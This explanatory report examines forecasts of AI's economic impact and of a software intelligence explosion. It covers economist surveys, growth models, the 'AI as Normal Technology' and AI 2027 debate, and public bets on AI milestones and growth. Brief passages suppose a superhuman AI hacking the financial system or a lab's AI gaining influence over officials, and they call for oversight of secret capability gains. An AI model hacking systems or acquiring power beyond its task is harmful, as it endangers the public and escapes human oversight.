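*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, reports the largest recent survey of economists on this subject. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic co-authors, the respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

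Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes it, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent.

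The median forecast for US economic growth was nevertheless 2.5 percent a year in every group, including people at AI companies. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, so the economists expected AI to add roughly half a percentage point to a full point. The experts predicted substantial economic effects in the rapid scenario.

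These headline figures are medians, so they are little guide to how likely anyone thinks very fast growth is. An economist could give a 15 percent chance to growth of 30 percent a year and still have a median forecast of 2.5 percent. Betting odds are a better guide. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the economist Benjamin Moll has bet against US output per person growing by 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033, at odds that imply a 20 percent chance of that happening. His own estimate is presumably lower, since he bet against it.

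Almost all of these numbers are about output. An economist who forecasts 2.5 percent growth may think a software explosion is unlikely, or that one would take a long time to affect hospitals and building sites. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that even unlimited free software would add at most a few percent to output, so an explosion that improved only software could hardly show up in the statistics.

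A low growth forecast is more informative when we also know what the forecaster thinks an explosion would lead to. Someone who believes that robots able to do any job would follow superhuman software within a year or two cannot easily think an early explosion is likely and also confidently forecast 2.5 percent growth. But the survey's headline results do not show how many of the economists believe this.

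Economists can forecast modest growth from AI and still consider it very important. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones calling AI likely the most transformative technology of the modern era. Jones also thinks that weak links could delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward. A chain works only if every link does, so an attacker has to break just one. AI that is superhuman at software engineering could therefore do great harm by hacking the financial system long before it makes people much richer.

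### Loops that strengthen each other

Other economists reach very different conclusions using similar tools. Trammell and Korinek review models of an economy in which machines can do essentially all work. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone would speed up this increase but might not cause it. These findings broadly support Erdil and Barnett.

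Davidson and colleagues combine feedback loops across research and the wider economy. Loops that are too weak to accelerate progress separately can do so together. As a made-up example, suppose that each doubling of cumulative research, done by AI, brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of the computing power that a given budget buys. Either loop alone would fade, because r would be only 0.6. But the size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so each doubling of research produces 1.2 doublings of the workforce, and progress accelerates. If a richer economy also spends more on chips, the combined loop is stronger.

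The hardware part of this loop takes time, since factories have to produce the new chips and companies have to install them. Because the loop depends on these chips, an economist could expect a singularity from software and hardware combined and still give the software-only version a low probability.

Davidson and colleagues say that if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity, which arrives within six years in their simulation. Jones and Tonetti would agree that fast enough automation would overcome bottlenecks, because growth in their own model explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links. The two teams differ mainly in how fast they assume automation will advance. Data from 1950 to 2023 favor the slower rate, but no machine could do a researcher's job during that period.

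Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the slowest tasks. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030 and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones gives examples of work that people will probably still do for decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

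The logic is sound, but there is little evidence for the date. The post relies partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which come mostly from software work, and assumes that the trend carries over to physical tasks. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a robot race in 2005. If people were no longer a bottleneck, other things would be. The blogger expects energy to be one of them, and AI cannot create more land or natural resources. Even with these limits, growth might be many times faster than today's.

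### Weak links inside a laboratory

An AI laboratory does far fewer kinds of work than a whole economy. It doesn't treat patients or teach young children, almost all of its work happens on computers, and a single management team can reorganize all of it. AI could therefore remove every human bottleneck from AI research while most of the economy still depended on people.

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti), says that AI's effect on a field of research depends on what share of the research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He applies this to fields from cancer drugs to software design. In AI research, the first two factors are probably favorable, but the third is less so because researchers still need compute for experiments and data for training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers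 an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both as possible limits on software progress.

The formula for free tasks can also be applied to a laboratory. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, people contribute about a third of research input and compute contributes two-thirds. With those shares, unlimited free researchers would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 at an elasticity of 0.3, 1.5 at 0.5, and about 2.5 at 0.7, the ceiling implied by Erdil and Barnett's example.

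METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the two lower values are too low for AI research. It implies that human researchers with AI assistants achieved a software speed-up of about 2.6-fold on the central estimate and 1.5-fold at the bottom of the range. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited perfect researchers could achieve no more than 1.5-fold. Unless Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute, the elasticity in its laboratory is probably higher than the one Jones and Tonetti use for the economy.

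Jones and Tonetti's seventy years of data also come from economies in which machines became abundant and human labor held back growth. In a software explosion, automated researchers would be abundant and chips would be scarce, so the data cannot show how well a laboratory would cope with a chip shortage.

A company also cannot remove the computing bottleneck through automation. Once a machine can do a human task, that task stops holding back the rest of the work, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can only learn to use them better. Computing power may be a laboratory's only lasting bottleneck, but by Ho and Whitfill's figures it accounts for two-thirds of the research.

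## Slow diffusion and the "normal technology" view

Economists who forecast slow growth from AI mostly point to work that machines cannot yet do. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI improves quickly, because people and organizations need time to rearrange their work around it. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet, to which they compare AI.

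Most of their argument concerns what happens after a company has built a better AI, but a software intelligence explosion would happen earlier, inside the company. So a reader could accept nearly everything they say about the economy and still expect an intelligence explosion.

### Four stages between an invention and its effects

"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as affecting the economy in four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as coding agents. People start to use the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organizations, professions and laws adapt, which can take decades.

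Factories went through this with electricity. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring and training workers. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Narayanan said that this last stage has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents early.

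Safety concerns slow the stages after invention. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as judging who might commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

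Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more places and collect more data, but the process has taken over two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace, and privacy rules can prevent companies from pooling what they learn.

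Institutions can be even slower to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not modernizing it. Nobody can predict when an institution like this will reform, whereas individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably.

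### How fast people and firms are adopting AI

In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, according to a study discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. But most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that AI raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it.

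In US Census surveys, the share of firms using AI rose steadily from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, or about half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. The share does not measure how much each firm uses AI or whether the firm has changed anything else to make AI more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. O'Reilly quotes figures of fewer than 1 percent for free users and fewer than 7 percent for paying users. Then GPT-5 started choosing the mode automatically, and use rose dramatically. Habits had held back adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but a single change to the product largely removed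 the obstacle.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sees rapid adoption in similar evidence. Its summer 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without waiting for the hospital to buy anything.

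Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors used chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The results of the two surveys of doctors probably differ so much because their questions were different. Both mostly concern advice that a doctor can ignore. Letting AI make the decision is a much larger step, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption is mainly about that.

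### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating intelligence as a single scale on which AI could vastly exceed people. They prefer to consider power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable.

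Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think an AI becomes dangerous on a large scale only if people also let it acquire power. They would focus on preventing that, through measures such as audits, monitoring and giving each system access only to what its task requires.

The distinction is more a reason to expect limited consequences from a software explosion than a reason to think one unlikely. If an AI company's software efficiency improved a thousandfold in a year, the company would have far more capable AI, but the AI would at first control only what the company had connected it to. Narayanan and Kapoor would still say that people had time to decide how to use it.

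AI Futures Project doubts that capability and power would remain separate for long, because a laboratory with superhuman AI could use it to influence officials and overcome bureaucratic obstacles. The group also finds the complaint about defining intelligence unhelpful. It cites a partly humorous 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same style of argument to conclude that no machine can be larger than a person, since "larger" could refer to height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person despite that ambiguity.

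Narayanan answers that many tasks have limits no amount of intelligence can remove. Nobody will forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Testing a new drug can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He and Kapoor think good human forecasters with simple tools are already close to the limit of how well anyone can predict elections. These limits are reasons to expect less from superhuman AI in medicine or politics, but they do not show that AI research is close to a similar limit. Forethought roughly estimates that the limit on software is at least six factors of ten away.

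### Their reasons for doubting fast self-improvement

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay devotes only a few paragraphs to the speed of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor say their main argument would hold even if research became arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use. They also give several reasons to doubt that research will speed up that much.

AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and the Transformer has dominated for most of a decade despite known weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. Many more AI-written papers could therefore produce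 little progress.

This would lower r, but the published estimates already include some of the effect because they come from years in which human researchers were following one another in this way. The argument is a reason to lower those estimates only if automated researchers follow one another more than people do. They might, especially if thousands of them are copies of one model, but nobody has measured whether they do.

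Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the role of AI in research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project agrees and replies that its own forecast contains no sudden jump either, but smooth growth can still become extremely fast.

Their remaining reason is that more work may lie ahead than people expect. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. People who say today that AI lacks only one ingredient, such as the ability to learn from few examples, may again be mistaking a long series of problems for one. In the follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, their term for AI that builds better AI. They added that they had since found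 many more unsolved problems than they had expected.

### What changed in 2026

By July 2026 Narayanan had moved somewhat away from "nowhere close". In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, he asked his audience to suppose that a company achieves recursive self-improvement within the next year, and he described it as achievable in the laboratory. The title page of his slides lists a part called "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement" (Narayanan, 2026).

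Some of this change is a matter of definition. A company could claim self-improvement if a language model suggested thousands of small changes to a training program and kept the ones that passed a test. Narayanan regards this as an elaborate version of older automated methods. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas feed into AI, which he thinks is still very far away.

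He expects AI to keep doing best where it can check its own answers. Speed and efficiency are easy to check, so he thinks near-term self-improvement could raise them greatly. Nobody knows how to test for creativity, and he suspects that AI lacks some of what makes people creative. For instance, a person can sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it, but current models cannot improve themselves like this while they work. He presents these ideas as hypotheses that still need testing.

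Narayanan's concession about efficiency is more significant than it looks, because efficiency gains drive the software loop. If he accepts large gains but still doubts an explosion, he has to hold that the extra AI researchers they make possible would add little, since all of them would lack the judgment that research depends on. His objection then treats creativity as a weak link of the kind growth economists describe, and it would fail if AI acquired enough of that judgment.

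Narayanan has been consistent about the economic effects of self-improvement. O'Reilly had earlier quoted him as saying that it would not be "an exception to these patterns" of slow diffusion. In the keynote, he distinguished self-improvement from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four guarantees any of the others. He added that the normal technology framework holds unless a future discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement, makes later effects unlike earlier ones.

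Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, also shows some shift in their views. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900 (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They complained that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also accepted that there is growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

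### Why they give no probability

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Their follow-up guide, the transcript of Narayanan's keynote and their joint article with the *AI 2027* group contain no probability of a software intelligence explosion either.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust probability estimates when people use them to decide policy on AI risk. They argue that a sound probability can come from a record of similar events, as when an insurer works out the chance of a car accident, or from an exact model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their answers often differ by a factor of ten or more.

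This criticism applies fairly well to a software explosion. There are no earlier cases to count, and although there is a model, the published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty about existing facts, which more evidence can reduce, from uncertainty about choices that nobody has made yet. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements soon settled whether it was on course. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, depends on future choices. Uncertainty about the returns to software research seems closer to the first kind. Experiments of the kind that Ho and Whitfill propose could reduce it, although the date at which AI takes over the research depends partly on decisions about money and safety.

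Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff scenarios but refuse to give a probability. They say they are describing what they regard as the median outcome. As with the economists' growth forecasts, a median doesn't show how likely they think the extremes are, so any probability a reader attributes to them would be the reader's own guess.

Their research does include probabilities for questions that will soon have a clear answer. Kirgis and colleagues, a team that includes both men, asked twelve collaborators to predict how well AI agents would write research papers. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither of the two papers did. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents solved all but one of the technical problems.

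### The loop inside a laboratory

AI Futures Project's main reply on diffusion is that if hospitals take twenty years to adopt AI, that does not by itself delay an AI company that uses AI to improve AI. In its scenario, the AI companies are among the first organizations to matter, and they are lightly regulated, skilled with the technology and already using their latest models internally. METR's finding that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic supports this.

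Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar exception for misuse. In another newsletter post from May 2026, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption, which is why they address misuse in a separate argument. An AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for other organizations to adopt AI either.

Their best answer is that the self-improvement loop depends on experience from the outside world. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, they predict that developers will not produce AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything through laboratory work alone. They think the AI will have to learn from use, at the pace the world allows, and that a shortage of real-world data could hold back self-improvement.

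Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for AI that can do everything. Medical judgment depends on experience with patients, and an AI laboratory cannot generate the experience of running a court or a building site. For AI research, though, the developer and the user are the same organization, so most of the limits they describe are much weaker.

| What slows learning from use | Medicine or driving | AI research in a laboratory |
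|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | People may die | Usually wasted computation, unless an agent does harm outside |
| Outside approval | Regulators and insurers | Little for internal research |
| Unwritten knowledge | Spread over many organizations | Held by colleagues, with much of the work in code and logs |
| Access to data | Restricted by privacy and ownership | The company's own records |
| Time to get an answer | Often months or years | Minutes for a small test, months for a large training run |

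The limit in the last row is the most serious for a laboratory, and it again concerns compute and experiments. The first could also matter, because a company that stopped its training runs after an accident would face the same kind of safety limit as a maker of self-driving cars.

Unreliability is another barrier that is weaker inside a laboratory. Narayanan's group found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time is useless for many businesses. But if a laboratory can test results automatically, it can run the agent three times and keep a successful result. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. This does not work for research that nobody can check quickly.

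Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Building was perhaps a third of the work before coding agents, and he thinks AI has shortened only that part. If the same split held in AI research and building became instantaneous, the whole job would go at most 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI raised the overall pace at Anthropic to about 1.8 times its earlier level, though the range includes 1.5. If the central estimate is right, either building makes up more of AI research than of software engineering, or AI is already helping with the other parts. Building could make up more because a laboratory that is its own customer presumably has less delivering to do.

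### Testing agents on open-ended research

Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to test the part of AI research that has no automatic check. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and extra credits for experiments, so the two failed papers provide more information than the verdicts alone.

Each agent spent less than half its budget for the model, even though both could see what remained and were encouraged to use it. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both began with their most ambitious ideas, dropped them after small, weak experiments, and ended up defending the least interesting conclusion. The human experts scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

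The agents also had access to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims.

The experiment cannot show whether AI reviewers recognize quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same results. If AI can already recognize bad research better than it can produce good research, that could be good news for proponents. Developers could use the reviews as a training signal, and open-ended research would start to resemble the tasks that AI learns quickly.

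Kirgis and colleagues list further weaknesses. The experts who graded the papers knew that AI had written them, and these experts had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The team also does not know how much progress at AI companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a metric that a computer can measure. This uncertainty matters more than the sample size because, if most progress comes from measurable improvements, an agent that cannot write a good conference paper could still sustain the loop of AI improving AI.

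Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give a real reason to doubt that AI will soon do all of AI research, which is that the work requires judgment and creativity. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy adds little to that doubt.

### The exchange with the *AI 2027* group

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* happened to come out two weeks apart in April 2025, and readers soon treated them as opposites. Kapoor debated Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team, and Narayanan debated Kokotajlo. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast that, in his 2021 essay about the world of 2026, his predictions about society were less successful than those about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions eerily accurate, and they take the difference as support for their view that AI's effects on society are harder to predict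 than its capabilities.

In its written reply, AI Futures Project calls self-improvement the key disagreement and is surprised that the original essay treats it as a side issue. The group expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and then to make most claims about what AI cannot do obsolete. On learning from the world, it points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took decades because their software needed far more experience than a person does, and the group sees no reason for AI to keep needing so much.

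This is a good objection to treating the history of self-driving cars as a fixed limit on how fast AI can progress. It is weaker as a forecast because the group assumes that AI will need less data as it improves, which is disputed. A teenager learning to drive also starts with sixteen years of experience moving around in the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Scott Alexander, who worked on the reply, had mostly talked past them. They said self-improvement is not central to their disagreement because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the AI. This answer works as a claim about how much power AI would have, but it does little to resolve the disagreement about the self-improvement loop itself.

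### What the two sides agree on

The two teams found more agreement when they wrote together. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 that was meant to find strong disagreements about the near future. It failed to find any. Carlini then drafted the joint Asterisk article, which sets out eleven points:

1. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper.
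2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future.
3. AI will probably reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
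8. Transparency, independent audits and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow the industry.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be bad, and governments should watch for it.

Under the first point, both teams predict that when AI automates part of AI research, something else will become the bottleneck, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically. The *AI 2027* group expects dramatic acceleration only once AI does all of the research. The article gives no threshold for "dramatic", so it is unclear whether the doubling that METR reported at Anthropic a year later qualifies.

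They still disagree widely about what comes later. When the article appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. All three dates had moved two to four years later since April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Both teams expect adoption to be gradual before strong AGI, so today's adoption figures do little to decide between them. Either team would predict a rise from 18 to 22 percent of firms in eight months. A much faster rise would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but it would be only indirect evidence about a software feedback loop inside an AI lab.

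The joint article gives no agreed list of evidence that would change anyone's mind, although both teams want measurements that could distinguish between their two predicted futures. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to naming a test when they accept that the normal technology view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also say that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about many things at once. They do not think one impressive or disappointing model should change anybody's view.

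The *AI 2027* team has not set a formal test for changing its views, but it treats results on research engineering benchmarks as important evidence about automated AI research. It had already moved its dates later because of events and improvements to its forecasting model. Narayanan and Kapoor put much less weight on those benchmarks, because high scores may not carry over to real work. The same result could therefore change the *AI 2027* team's views substantially while barely affecting Narayanan and Kapoor's.

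The *AI 2027* team thinks self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data could hold it back. Both groups still agree that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They want information about capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control to reach the public quickly, which would also give outsiders a way to see whether a self-improvement loop had started.

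## Bets and debates with proponents

Some of the people in this dispute have put money on their forecasts. Every bet has a break-even probability, the chance of the event at which neither side expects to gain. If one person stakes $1 that something will happen and another stakes $4 that it won't, that probability is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. Presumably the first person thinks the event is more likely than that and the second thinks it is less likely. The bets so far are about test scores and economic growth, which relate only indirectly to a software intelligence explosion.

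### The 2022 bet on benchmarks

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven listed milestones would happen by a set deadline. They were responding to a post that gave more than a 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years.

1. AI scores above 80 percent in every subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
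2. A company trains a single model with more than 10^30 operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to buy from cloud providers.
3. AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
4. AI solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one answer to each.
5. AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
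6. A robot washes dishes, unloads them from the dishwasher and puts them away without breaking any, at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds that at least two milestones would happen by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version that ran to the start of 2030. He would win $500 or lose $1,500, so he needed to be more than 75 percent sure of winning to expect a profit.

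At those odds, the two sides did not have to disagree much to bet. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet but took it because the odds were good enough. A reader objected that someone who put the chance of dangerous AI at 30 percent had no reason to accept a bet that required 75 percent confidence, even if the milestones were easier to reach than dangerous AI.

A few months later, Google's Minerva model scored just over 50 percent on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, the probabilities at which he would expect to break even.

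Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost three years before the first deadline. GPT-4 averaged well above 80 percent on MMLU, though it was not clear whether it had passed 80 in every subject. Barnett had said he was considering paying early because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023. The post records his concession in one line and includes no lessons from him. One of the winners confirmed that both men had paid.

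Barnett explained his mistakes in a comment on a prediction market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He wrote that his timelines had been too long, and that he had not noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss. For example, the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would have passed the second milestone in another three and a half years. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. The 100,000-mile requirement was also weaker than he had thought, since most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime. The only prediction he still thought fundamentally right was the one about the dishes.

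Barnett and Besiroglu's bet was about how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. None of the seven milestones involves AI speeding up its own development, and Barnett said he chose benchmarks because people with very different views of a takeoff could bet on them. The loss therefore doesn't affect the arguments about r and experimental compute. But it should reduce confidence that AI is far from being able to do research, which is one reason a skeptic might give for a low overall probability.

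Over two years, Barnett moved his median date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the mid-2030s were the most likely time for that transformation, and attributed the much later median to delays from things like regulation and war. He said his basic model had not changed.

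### Bets on explosive growth

By July 2023 Barnett had switched sides and was betting that AI would make the world economy grow explosively. His opponent was Ted Sanders, who sees very little chance of that by 2043. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms. Barnett wins if, in any year before January 1, 2043, either real gross world product (the world's total output, adjusted for inflation) or world energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. Sanders then pays him what $4,000 invested in a US stock fund on July 1, 2023 is worth. Otherwise Barnett pays Sanders what $1,000 invested in the same fund on that date is worth.

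Later that month, Barnett made a similar bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who already expected to lose an earlier AI bet to him. Caplan stakes $2,000 against $500, also in stock-market value, and only world output counts. The bet is void if either man dies before it resolves. Both bets break even at a probability of 20 percent.

Barnett's argument was that companies can build chips much faster than people can raise children, and can copy software cheaply, so the AI workforce could grow quickly while also improving itself. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way of any great technology. He thinks the political ones are the hardest to remove, and gives the examples of building permits and the decades of regulation that held back nuclear power. Nor does he think AI could talk regulators out of it, because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be. (He also asks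 how world output could more than double in a year, but his own terms require a rise of only 30 percent.)

Barnett can bet on explosive growth while doubting a software explosion, because he expects the growth to come from broad automation and would win the bet whatever caused it. In early 2025, he gave a median of slightly more than 20 years until growth reaches 30 percent, which suggests a chance somewhat below one half by 2043, but still far above 20 percent.

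Caplan made another bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but has not decided whether for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, real world output is plausibly at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The amounts rise with inflation. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined probability of a boom or a catastrophe on that scale is about 17 percent.

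Caplan judges his own bet. He has promised to count production that official statistics would miss, such as things AI systems build in space for their own purposes. The word "plausibly" also makes it easier for Karnofsky to win. If either man dies, nobody pays, but one of three backup judges will still name a winner.

The two kinds of growth bet could have opposite results. World output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew by 7.2 percent a year, so Karnofsky could win without any year of 30 percent growth. If output grew by 3 percent in nineteen of those years and 30 percent in the other, it would be about 2.3 times as large at the end, so Barnett would win and Karnofsky would lose.

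The largest bet dates from August 15–16, 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho (who is not Epoch's Anson Ho) stake $240,000 that it won't. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists three separate bets, all at four to one. MacAskill risks $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho, whose stakes total $200,000.

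The bettors use official quarterly figures and compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier. Moll proposed this rule so that a recovery from a recession would not count. Suppose output per person fell from 100 to 88, then rose to 102 a year later. It would have grown 16 percent in a year but would be only 2 percent above its old peak. MacAskill asked for a rule that only humans count as people, since output per person would look much lower if statisticians ever included AI systems in the population.

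If any quarter qualifies, MacAskill's side wins at once. Moll's side wins if none has qualified by the first official estimate for the last quarter of 2033, expected in early 2034. All payments rise with consumer prices. Moll would give MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet relies on the participants' reputations. Marginal Revolution sided with Moll but thought neither side was bluffing.

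| Bet, with the side predicting the event first | Event | Deadline | Stakes, for and against the event | Break-even probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. and Barnett with Besiroglu | At least two of seven AI milestones | Start of 2026 | $500 and $500 | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger and Barnett with Besiroglu | Same | Start of 2030 | $1,500 and $500 | 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
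| Barnett and Sanders | World output or energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 and $4,000, in a stock fund | 20% | Open |
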